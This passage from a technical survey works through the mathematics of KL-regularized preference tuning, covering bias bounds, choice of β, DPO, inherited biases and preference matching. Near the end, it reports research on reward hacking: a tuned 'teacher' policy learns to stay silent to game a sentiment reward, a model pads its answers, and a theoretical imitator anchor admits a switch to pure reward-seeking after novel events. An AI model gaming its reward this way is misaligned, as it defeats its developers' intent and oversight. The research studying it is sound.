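At β = 0.1, the limit on the bias is 0.07 if the base gives a best answer half the time, and 0.46 if it does so 1% of the time. If the base does so once in a million tries, the limit is 1.4, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The true bias can be well below the limit. In the chewing-gum example at β = 0.25, the limit is 0.25 × log 20 = 0.75, but the optimum loses only 0.09. Müller and Cayci also prove a tighter limit, which subtracts the optimum's divergence from the reference before multiplying by β. In this example, it is 0.25 × (3.00 − 2.54), or about 0.12.

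For free text, the probability of the single best wording may be extremely small, which makes the limit on the bias large. A small change to the proof avoids this by counting every answer within τ of the highest reward as good enough and redefining ρ as the base's total probability for all of these answers. The bias is then at most τ + β log(1/ρ). Suppose the best wording has a base probability of 10⁻³⁰, but answers with rewards within 0.05 of the highest have a total probability of 10%. At β = 0.1, the limit falls from 6.9 to 0.28.

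With many prompts, log(1/ρ) has to be averaged over them, so the prompts on which the base almost never succeeds dominate the average. If a base finds a best answer half the time on half the prompts and once in a million tries on the others, it succeeds about 25% of the time overall, and its average log(1/ρ) is 7.3. The average is only 1.4 for a base that succeeds 25% of the time on every prompt.

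### Choosing β for the amount of data

Suppose the shortfall is 1/(βn), leaving out constants and coverage. The bound on the true-reward loss is then

β log(1/ρ) + 1/(βn).

At β = 0.1 and ρ = 1%, 10,000 ratings bring the estimation error down to 0.001, but the bias term stays at 0.46 however many ratings follow. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

best β = 1/√(n log(1/ρ)), and a total of 2√(log(1/ρ)/n).

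| Ratings (n) | Base's chance of a best answer (ρ) | Best β | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.0047 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0027 | 0.074 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.00047 | 0.0043 |

A base that is 50 times as likely to give a best answer cuts the bound to about 40% of its value. Collecting 100 times as many ratings cuts it to a tenth, whatever the base. So in this worst-case bound, a better base improves the constant but not the rate at which the bound shrinks as ratings are added.

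The best β for the true reward is of order 1/√n, which is also where the slow rate replaces the fast one, so tuning β this way loses the faster learning that the penalty provided. A pessimistic learner can do as well with almost no penalty, because the bias disappears as β approaches zero, while the weak-penalty bound that Ji and colleagues proved, √(SAC/n), does not grow. The base matters more in this bound, because the coverage ratio C approaches 1/ρ when β is small. With ρ = 1% instead of 50%, the bound is about seven times as large, compared with 2.6 times in the simple formula.

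Direct preference optimization does not have that option. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared DPO with the two-stage method of fitting a reward model and then training a policy. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and that the logarithms of the policy's probabilities are, up to normalization, weighted sums of d_P features. Leaving out constants and a factor for coverage, their bounds on the loss of true reward are

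- two-stage training: β KL(π*, π₀) + √(d_R/n),
- DPO: β KL(π*, π₀) + d_P/(βn).

In the two-stage bound, the estimation error does not depend on β, so developers can remove the bias by setting β to zero. But the estimation error in the DPO bound grows without limit as β falls. According to *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, the best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n), which again gives the slow rate. With 100 policy features and 10,000 comparisons, that is about 0.1.

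If no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, two-stage training has an additional error that more data cannot remove. The corresponding error for DPO is proportional to β, so it shrinks if developers lower β as the amount of data grows. Nika and colleagues do not use pessimism, so their coverage factor can be large if the comparisons provide little information about some of the features.

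### The same pattern in support vector machines

Statisticians knew about this difference between objective and loss long before anyone tuned language models on preferences. A support vector machine, for example, fits a linear classifier by minimizing the average loss on the examples plus λ/2 times the squared size of the coefficients. Here λ plays the role of β, and the penalty pulls the coefficients toward zero instead of toward a pretrained model.

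*Fast Rates for Regularized Objectives* (Sridharan, Srebro and Shalev-Shwartz, 2008) proves that for a fixed λ the penalized objective approaches its optimum at a rate of 1/n, with no special conditions on the noise. In the paper's simulation, with 300 input dimensions and λ = 0.8, the objective converged at roughly 1/n, but the classifier's expected loss converged at only about 1/√n. Both rates are relative to the same regularized optimum, so inherited bias does not explain the difference.

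At the regularized optimum, the reward gained by moving slightly further from the reference equals the added penalty. The objective is therefore flat there, but the reward still slopes. As a result, a small error in the policy changes the objective in proportion to the square of the error, but changes the reward in proportion to the error itself.

For example, suppose one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, the reference gives each a probability of 50%, and β = 0.5. The optimum gives the better answer a probability of 73.1%.

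| Estimated gap | Probability of the better answer | Shortfall on the objective | True reward lost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 69.0% | 0.0021 | 0.021 |
| 0.45 | 71.1% | 0.0005 | 0.010 |

Halving the error cuts the shortfall to a quarter but only halves the loss of true reward. If the learner instead overestimates the gap as 0.6, the policy earns 0.019 more true reward than the optimum. These gains and losses largely cancel over many datasets, but a developer usually has only one.

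*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares a policy with the regularized optimum but leaves the penalty out of the loss, because in many practical settings only the unpenalized cost matters. It bounds this loss by the total difference between the two policies' probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, that difference is at most of order √(shortfall/β), so a shortfall of 1/(βn) in the regularized objective gives a bound of order 1/(β√n).

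The fast rate on the objective still helps bound the true loss. Sridharan and colleagues split the classifier's loss as above, with half the squared size of some good predictor in place of log(1/ρ). Balancing the terms gave a λ and a total that were both of order 1/√n. When they repeated the calculation with the older, slower bound on the objective, the total fell only like n^(−1/3). With a million examples, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001.

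If the size of the good predictor is unknown, setting λ to 1/√n, up to a constant, keeps the rate and worsens only the constant. The same holds for a KL penalty when ρ is unknown. With β = 1/√n, the bound is (log(1/ρ) + 1)/√n. For ρ = 1% and 10,000 ratings, this is 0.056, compared with 0.043 for the best β.

Liu made a similar point about multi-step tasks in November 2026. With a uniform reference, A actions per state and H effective steps, the regularized optimum is within βH log A of the best true value. A developer who wants accuracy ε on the true reward alone therefore needs a β of about ε/(H log A). With 10 steps, four actions and ε = 0.5, that is 0.036. Since this β is smaller than ε, the sample count KH³/(ε × max(ε, β)) becomes KH³/ε², the same as for learning without a penalty.

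At the other extreme, a very strong penalty makes data unnecessary. Liu proved that in every such task, the reference's shortfall on the regularized objective is at most H³/(8β). With H = 10 steps and β = 1,000, the reference is within 0.125 of the optimum on an objective whose largest possible value is 10. For a single step, the shortfall is β log E[exp(r/β)] − E[r], where both averages are over the reference's answers. Hoeffding's lemma bounds this by 1/(8β), the limit mentioned earlier.

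### When the best answer is clearly better

The limit β log(1/ρ) allows for any pattern of rewards. If a clear gap separates the best answers from the rest, the bias falls much faster as β decreases. With two answers whose rewards differ by g, the closed form gives

bias = g / [1 + (ρ/(1 − ρ)) exp(g/β)].

For a gap of 0.5, this works out as follows.

| β | Bias at ρ = 1% | Limit β log(1/ρ) | Bias at ρ = 50% | Limit β log(1/ρ) |
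|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 2.3 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.23 | 0.00002 | 0.03 |

At ρ = 1%, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the bias to about a hundredth of its previous value. The drop is this sharp because the exponential has to outweigh the base's odds of 99 to 1 against the better answer. The two balance at β = g/log 99, or about 0.11, where the policy gives each answer half the time. Above that value the policy favors the worse answer, as the base does, and well below it the bias is close to zero.

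Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, proved that this pattern holds generally in linear programming, which minimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints. Choosing probabilities for a list of answers is a simple case. The entropic penalty corresponds to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. For d answers, the bias is exponentially small once β is below g/(1 + log d), and Weed's lower bounds show that this threshold is about right. If one answer in 1,000 is best and the others are worse by 0.5, the penalized optimum loses at least 0.25 unless β is below about 0.08.

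The result remains useful when several solutions are nearly tied for best. Weed also showed that one can count all solutions within τ of the best as good enough and use the gap between these and the rest, which adds at most τ to the error.

Müller and Cayci extended the exponential law to tasks with many steps and any reference policy that gives every action some probability. Here the gap is the smallest amount of reward lost by taking one suboptimal action and acting optimally afterwards. They proved that the bias falls like exp(−gap/β), up to a factor that is a power of 1/β, and gave a lower bound of the same form. Earlier work had shown only that the bias is at most proportional to β.

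Even without a penalty, the base still influences the policy if training is short. Natural policy gradient is a reinforcement-learning method that scales each update by its effect on the policy's probabilities. Müller and Cayci showed that an idealized version with infinitely small steps and no penalty, started from the reference, passes through every regularized optimum and reaches the one for penalty weight β at time 1/β. This is easy to check for a single prompt, because the policy at time t is proportional to π₀(y) exp(t r(y)). An idealized run that stops at t = 20 has exactly the same bias as a penalty with β = 0.05.

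When the gap is known, the fast rate does carry over to the true reward. If β is set to g/log(n/ρ), the bias is at most g/n and the estimation error is about log(n/ρ)/(gn), so the total falls like 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. With g = 0.5, ρ = 1% and 10,000 ratings, β is 0.036 and the bound on the loss is about 0.003, compared with 0.043 without a gap. Little of this improvement is due to the penalty, since plain reward maximization also learns very quickly when the gap is large compared with the noise.

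For a given β, the bias is largest when the gap is moderate. At β = 0.1 and ρ = 1%, the worst gap is about 0.36 and produces a bias of 0.26, more than half of the general limit. At β = 0.01 and the same ρ, the worst gap is 0.036 and the bias is 0.026. The general limit is therefore the right order of magnitude when the gap is unknown. A real set of prompts has many different gaps. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the base gives the better of two answers half the time, the average bias is about 0.8β², or 0.008 at β = 0.1. If the base gives the better answer 1% of the time, the average bias at the same β is 0.12.

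### An anchor learned from experts

The bias is also small if the reference is close to an excellent policy, even when β is large. This is the idea behind *Demonstration-Regularized RL*. The learner first watches an expert act, then fits a policy that imitates the expert, called a clone, and finally learns from rewards with a KL penalty toward the clone. The loss of true reward is at most

expert's own loss + shortfall on the regularized objective + β KL(expert, clone).

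The proof is the same three-step argument, with the expert in place of the best policy. Unlike with an ordinary base model, the last divergence shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. With S states, A actions, H steps and N demonstrations, it is at most about SAH/N, up to logarithmic factors. The learner can therefore use a larger β when it has more demonstrations, up to εN/(SAH) if the bias must stay below ε. With 10 states, four actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, this limit is 1 after 4,000 demonstrations and 10 after 40,000.

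Substituting this β into the fast rate for the regularized objective, H⁵S²A/(βε), gives the number of trials needed for accuracy ε on the true reward:

H⁶S³A²/(Nε²).

The number of trials is of order 1/ε² without demonstrations and 1/(Nε²) with N demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations cut the number of trials to a tenth. For a fixed N, the number of trials still grows like 1/ε², which is the slow rate in the general bound. If N grows like 1/ε, the number of trials also grows only like 1/ε, and the fast rate holds for the true reward.

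The same approach works when the learner has only comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The clone generates the trajectories, the learner fits a reward to the comparisons, and training penalizes distance from the clone. The theorem requires at least on the order of 1/ε demonstrations and 1/ε comparisons. It requires neither pessimism nor a separate coverage condition, because the policy stays very close to the clone that produced the data. This is a simplified version of the usual pipeline for language models, where fine-tuning on good example answers takes the place of cloning.

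Much of this guarantee comes from the demonstrations. If the expert always chooses the same action in the same state, then with that many demonstrations the clone alone is already within order ε of the best policy, and learning from comparisons does not improve the guarantee. The same is true of a perfect expert, if the learner uses a suitable imitation method. Learning from comparisons helps when the expert is somewhat random and slightly worse than the best policy, because imitation alone then guarantees only a loss of order √ε instead of ε, for example 0.1 instead of 0.01.

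An anchor learned from demonstrations can also do harm. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that with commonly used reference policies, training can become slow and unstable and end in a poor policy. A non-parametric reference, which does not compress the demonstrations into a fixed set of parameters, solved the problem on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. The theorem in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* covers only clones that give every action a nonzero probability. In its simplest setting, the clone adds one to the count of each action, so an action that the expert never took in 100 visits to a state with four actions still gets a probability of 1/104. Without this minimum, the penalty for an action missing from the demonstrations would be infinite.

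For a language model, the theorem guarantees little unless the people who wrote the example answers perform nearly as well as the best policy. It bounds the model's loss relative to these writers, so any gap between them and the best policy remains in the bound.

### When the regularized objective is the right target

Developers train on a proxy reward that they may not want to maximize, although the discussion so far has treated the penalty as distorting a reward they would like to maximize. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the penalty is meant to let the reward rise without over-optimization, and much research in the field is about how best to use a "KL budget". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends moving the model far enough to improve it, but not so far that training optimizes the proxy where it is unreliable.

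A short calculation makes this precise. Let r̂ be the proxy reward and r the true one. The derivation of the regularized optimum implies that, for any function f of the answers,

E_π[f] − β KL(π, π₀) ≤ β log E_π₀[exp(f/β)].

Taking f to be the proxy's error, r̂ − r, and rearranging gives

R(π) ≥ E_π[r̂] − β KL(π, π₀) − β log E_π₀[exp((r̂ − r)/β)].

The first two terms on the right are the regularized objective for the proxy. The last term depends on the proxy's errors on the reference's answers but not on π. So maximizing the regularized objective also maximizes a lower bound on the true reward.

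Suppose the errors on the reference's answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The last term is then 0.04/(2β). At β = 0.1, the true reward of a policy 2 nats from the reference is at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 below its proxy reward. No other β gives a smaller bound for this policy. If large overestimates are too common, the last term can be infinite, in which case the bound does not limit the gap between proxy and true reward.

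In this calculation, the best β for a given divergence is proportional to the size of the proxy's errors. If the errors come only from too few ratings, they shrink like 1/√n, and β should shrink with them, as in the earlier balance. If people systematically prefer confident or long answers, more ratings do not reduce the resulting errors, and β should not go to zero however large the dataset becomes.

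An experiment in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) shows both effects on a small scale. As the researchers reduced the pull toward the original reference, performance rose and answers grew longer. When they removed it, the model exploited the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of its answers lacked an end-of-text marker.

The regularized objective is also the right target if the reference contains information that the reward lacks. In the Bayesian reading, the regularized optimum combines information from both, so the fast rate applies directly to what the developer wants.

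Whether this reading is reasonable depends on what the base's probabilities reflect. If the base rarely produces garbled sentences, that is useful evidence against them, which a reward model trained on fluent answers may lack. In the chewing-gum example, the base repeats the myth 70% of the time because people often repeat it, so it would be a mistake to treat that 70% as evidence for the answer.

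## Which flaws of the base survive training?

The bound β log(1/ρ) limits how much reward the anchor can cost, but it does not show which of the base's flaws cause the loss. The odds formula does. For a flawed answer f and a good answer g to the same prompt, it gives

p(f)/p(g) = [π₀(f)/π₀(g)] × exp(−(r(g) − r(f))/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward.

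### What the odds formula predicts

A flaw that does not affect the reward is as common after training as before. Suppose labelers can't tell real citations from invented ones, and 30% of the base's answers contain an invented one. If these answers don't differ from the rest in any other way that affects the reward, 30% of the tuned model's answers will also contain one, whether β is 10 or 0.001.

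Training can even make a flaw more common if the flaw tends to accompany something labelers like. Suppose labelers reward confident answers (reward 1) over hesitant ones (reward 0), and the base model gives each half the time. Invented citations appear in 60% of its confident answers and 20% of its hesitant ones, or 40% overall. Training with β = 1 raises the overall share to 49%, and the share approaches 60% as β approaches zero.

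A flaw that lowers the reward becomes rarer but doesn't vanish. Suppose the base is 9 times as likely to give a flawed answer as a good one, and the good answer's reward is 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means 55% of people prefer the good answer.

| β | Factor on the odds | Odds of the flawed answer | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
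| 0.2 | 0.37 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.16 to 1 | 14% |
| 0.02 | 0.000045 | 0.0004 to 1 | 0.04% |

The flawed answer remains more likely until β falls below 0.2/log 9, or about 0.09. Even at β = 0.02, the model gives the flawed answer to this prompt about 400 times in a million. The guarantee against collapse in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* therefore also preserves bad answers.

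If the base gives an answer zero probability, the tuned model can't give that answer either, because tuning only multiplies the base's probabilities. In practice, a neural network gives every possible text some probability, so these answers are extremely rare rather than impossible. If the base gives a flawed answer a trillion times as often as a good one, and the good answer's reward is higher by 1, the good answer becomes more likely than the flawed one only when β is below 0.036.

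Lowering β may reduce flaws that the reward penalizes, but it also magnifies the effect of errors in the reward, and Dymetman points out that it can sacrifice the base's variety. A network usually can't represent the regularized optimum, so training has to choose among the policies that the network can represent. Suppose one of them is correct 99% of the time at a divergence of 5 nats from the base, and another is correct 98% of the time at 1 nat. The first scores higher on the regularized objective if the 0.01 gain in accuracy exceeds the extra penalty of 4β. So when β is below 0.0025, training will give up most of the base's variety for one more percentage point of correct answers.

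*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for planning tasks. There the penalty keeps the probability of useful options from shrinking toward zero, which preserves diversity if the base is capable. But it also lowers accuracy on the training tasks, and it may hinder learning if the base is weak.

### When people disagree

On questions of taste or opinion, no answer is flawed in itself, but the mix of answers can be. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a model should give such answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. If 60% of people would choose coffee and 40% tea, a model that someone asks to suggest a drink should suggest coffee 60% of the time. With many possible answers, the target is

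π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

which extends the Bradley–Terry model to choices among more than two options. Xiao and colleagues call a policy with these probabilities *preference matching*.

At β = 1, the regularized optimum differs from this target by the factor π₀(y), so it matches people's preferences only if the reference gives every answer the same probability. For two answers, let a be the share that the reference gives the first answer and b the share of people who prefer it. The tuned model then gives the first answer with probability

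ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

If the base model suggests coffee 20% of the time and 60% of people prefer coffee, the tuned model suggests it 27% of the time when β = 1. More labels would not fix this, because the calculation already assumes a perfect reward. Other values of β cause a mismatch with people's preferences even when the base is split 50–50. With that base and β = 0.1, the tuned model suggests coffee 98% of the time.

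In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call *preference collapse*, a minority's preference has almost no effect on the model's output. If a is 0 or 1, the formula returns 0 or 1 whatever people prefer. If the base favors one answer over another by 99 to 1 and 90% of people prefer the second, the tuned model at β = 1 still gives the first 92% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues show that no other f-divergence removes the bias. They also say that stopping training early reduces it somewhat without eliminating it. A reduction is doubtful for bias that comes from the base, because stopping an idealized run earlier acts like a larger β and so keeps more of the base's preferences.

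One experiment tested how uneven real reference models are by sampling two answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open language models, and comparing the answers' probabilities. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be partly responsible, since every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1.

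But the odds between two opinions may not be lopsided even when the odds between two texts are. People can phrase "I would suggest tea" in thousands of ways, and an opinion's share is the total over all its phrasings. If all phrasings of an opinion have about the same reward, the odds formula applies to these totals, and the odds between them are probably much less extreme than those between two particular texts.

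### A regularizer that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues looked for a regularizer R(π) that makes preference matching optimal. The derivation is short.

1. For a single prompt, maximize Σ π(y)[r(y) + R(π(y))], subject to the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) equals the same constant for every answer.
2. A preference-matching policy has r(y) = log π(y) plus a constant, so R(π) + πR′(π) must equal −log π plus a constant.
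3. The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π, where the two constants have no effect on the optimum.

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the new objective is reward plus entropy. This is the usual objective with β = 1 and a uniform reference.

A uniform reference assigns gibberish and fluent prose the same probability, and the reward model was never trained to score gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with a uniform reference, its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's tokens are on average, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. They therefore applied the entropy term only to answers whose probability under the reference is at least a threshold α, and kept the usual penalty for all others. This uses the reference to identify natural text, but not to rank natural answers.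 Setting α = 1 restores the standard method.

They tested this version on a public dataset with 112,000 training examples about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured the KL divergence between the policy's preference and the reward model's on pairs of answers to held-out prompts. The table shows the settings for their main results.

| Model | Training | Mismatch | Perplexity | Entropy | Length | KL to reference |
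|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Standard | 2.23 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 108 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 254 | 0.07 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Standard | 1.16 | 6.81 | 1.85 | 110 | 0.02 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Matching, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 7.08 | 1.71 | 229 | 0.04 |

The mismatch fell by 29% in one case and 41% in the other, so most of it remained. Answers became more than twice as long, and entropy fell, although the new term was meant to raise it. The standard Llama model had hardly moved from its reference (its divergence of 0.01 is probably an average per token), so much of its mismatch probably predated reinforcement learning. The measure compares the policy with the reward model, not with people.

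### Is matching the right goal?

Preference matching is a poor goal for questions that have a correct answer. In the chewing-gum example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a preference-matching model repeats the myth 9% of the time, and more data does not lower that share. Xiao and colleagues require matching only for questions of opinion, where no single answer is correct.

Some labelers misread the answers or click carelessly, so even on questions of opinion, a 60–40 split among labels doesn't necessarily mean that 40% of people hold the minority view. A model that matches the labels reproduces these mistakes as if they were opinions.

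Other goals lead to other proportions. On the Bayesian reading that Korbak and colleagues defend, it would be a mistake to leave out the factor π₀(y). *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for a policy that gives each answer with probability proportional to its reward. In the chewing-gum example, that policy would never give the myth and would give the explained answer twice as often as the curt one. Adding a KL penalty would move the policy from those proportions toward the reference.

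The odds formula shows that KL-regularized tuning does not reproduce people's preferences. This is a defect only if the tuning was meant to reproduce them, which is a reasonable aim for a model that advises millions of people on matters of taste or politics.

### Biases that come with the starting weights

A tuned model can also resemble its base for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Training starts from the base's weights, and behavior that the training data don't affect may stay the same, with or without a reference model. Developers also build the reward model from a pretrained language model, whose preferences can end up in the reward. The odds formula covers neither effect, so a flaw's survival does not by itself show that the penalty preserved it.

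The clearest evidence that the starting weights shape a trained model's biases comes from Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions with example answers and, separately, on the other model's set. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked each model what share of a budget it would allocate, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%.

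Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On the silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping fits (1 is a perfect fit), grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even the highest score is low, so the groups overlap a lot. The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned. These models were all tuned on example answers, which normally involves no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the similarity.

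Some of these biases were barely measurable before tuning. One test measures whether a conclusion's plausibility sways judgments of valid arguments, with 0 meaning no bias. The pretrained OLMo and T5 models scored 0.04 and −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models positive. Pretraining seems to have set the direction of this bias, even though the bias appeared only after tuning.

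In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) studied dialect prejudice by giving models the same content in African American English and Standard American English and measuring how likely the models were to attribute various traits and jobs to the speaker. They then tuned Llama 3 8B on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, using DPO, ORPO and the reinforcement-learning method RLOO. None of the three methods changed the pattern of these covert associations much, though associations with explicitly named racial groups moved more. Training for three epochs instead of one, or on other preference datasets, made little difference to the covert pattern.

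ORPO uses no reference model, so this flaw can persist without an anchor. A simpler explanation is that the preference data contained little information about dialect, so the flaw had almost no effect on the reward. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO seemed to make the associations harder to change. For personality traits and texts with the same meaning, the average change was 0.053 with this step and 0.175 without it.

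### Can further tuning remove a preference?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested directly whether further training removes a model's existing bias. They used survey questions on which the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans in the United States differ. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of these answers to create 11 models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. They then tuned each model again on new mixtures, using different methods.

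A second round of supervised fine-tuning on new, roughly balanced data removed the preference in all 11 cases. DPO on balanced data changed the models little. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to bring a model with an extreme preference back to the middle.

This difference follows from the loss functions. On balanced data, the supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model gives both answers equally often, wherever it started. The DPO loss depends on how far the model's odds have moved from the reference model's odds. When each answer wins half the comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest if the odds haven't moved, so if DPO starts from the reference model, the preference stays. To bring odds of 99 to 1 to even at β = 0.1, the opposing answer would have to win 61% of the comparisons.

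This result is consistent with the anchor preserving a flaw, but the methods also differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers and compares their rewards. For some starting models, GRPO did not restore balance with any mixture of data. They suggest that GRPO gives a model little to learn from when almost all samples agree. If a model gives one answer 99% of the time, a group of eight samples is unanimous 92% of the time, and all the answers in a unanimous group get the same reward.

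Early preferences also had lasting effects in models whose preferences later training had reversed. Liu and colleagues took models that had been through three stages of training and tuned them further on answers opposed to their current preference. This flipped 83% of the relevant answers in models that had switched from Republican to Democratic, but only 28% in models that had been Democratic from the start.

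### Flaws that tuning adds

Other studies find political biases in tuned models that their bases don't show. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base and chat versions of seven models from seven developers. They gave the models descriptions of conflicts between two countries and asked which had acted more justifiably, then asked the opposite question to rule out a habit of choosing one option. Six of the seven bases were close to neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on a log-odds scale of favor toward China, and the chat version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1.

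In six of the seven families, the shift went in the direction expected from the developer's home country or region. With only seven families, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the bases may have biases that their questions don't bring out.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) places three base models near the center of a scale derived from US election surveys, and their instruction-tuned versions near strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also finds that instruction tuning moves models to the left, but its estimates for base models are very uncertain because those models answer survey questions badly. By contrast, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) finds that political stances in training data already correlate strongly with behavior in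 most base models, and that the correlation persists through later training.

These findings conflict less than they seem. A base model that answers inconsistently will score near the center on average whether or not it has absorbed a slant, and the models in *Planted in Pretraining* also scored near zero before tuning brought out their differences. Still, some biases clearly come from tuning, and the anchor does little to prevent them. By the odds formula, at β = 0.1 a reward difference of 0.31 is enough to cause a shift as large as Qwen's. Anchoring to a model that already has such a bias would help preserve the bias.

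### Biases that enter through the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a new output layer that produces a score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models derived from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those based on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models differed in the same way, even before instruction tuning.

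To rule out differences in feedback as the cause of the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. With another dataset, it took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from those based on the other two models after 100,000. A pair of reward models from other researchers showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the base's ability to generate text.

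This kind of inheritance can defeat a weak penalty. Suppose, as a simplification, that the learned reward equals the true reward plus c log π₀(y), so that it favors whatever the base finds likely. Substituting this into the closed form gives

p(f)/p(g) = [π₀(f)/π₀(g)]^(1 + c/β) × exp(−(r(g) − r(f))/β),

where r is the true reward. The base's preference now counts once through the penalty and c/β times through the reward. In the 9-to-1 example with c = 0.1, the reward model's bias toward the flawed answer is 0.1 × log 9 = 0.22, slightly more than the true difference of 0.2 against it. At β = 0.1, the flawed answer's share is then 92% instead of 55%, and as β approaches zero it rises to 100%. A developer who lowered β to remove the flaw would make it worse. Christian and colleagues accordingly say that changing the regularization addresses only half the problem.

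### An uncertain imitator as the anchor

The anchor is also meant to prevent behavior that the base would never produce. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that it may fail at this if the base is only an imitation of trusted people. Pretraining makes the divergence from the people to the base small, and the penalty limits the divergence from the tuned policy to the base, but together these don't limit the divergence from the tuned policy to the people.

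For example, suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01. A tuned policy identical to the imitator has a divergence of zero from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite, because it takes that action 1% of the time.

A careful imitator has to give such actions some probability, since it can't be certain what people would do in a situation it has never observed. Cohen and colleagues prove this formally for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the people's behavior and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

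1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data. Another hypothesis agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to earning as much reward as possible.
2. The past can't tell the two hypotheses apart. The second needs a slightly longer program, and if it needs k more bits, its weight is at least 2^(−k) times that of the first.
3. The imitator's predictions therefore contain the switching behavior with a weight w of roughly 2^(−k). A policy that follows this behavior has a KL divergence of at most log(1/w) from the imitator, however long it continues.

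With k = 20, w is about one in a million and the divergence is at most about 14 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty for switching is at most 1.4 units of reward, which a policy could recover in three turns if switching earned 0.5 more per turn. More training data barely helps, because simple events with no precedent keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues showed part of this in an experiment with a real base model, Mixtral-8x7B. The tuned policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, as scored by another model. They gave the policy a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation because they had not found a penalty weight that both allowed learning and restrained the policy afterwards.

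With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Nearly all the divergence came from the first few silent turns, because after those the base itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same, but less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the base's conversations to those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time, and to those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time.

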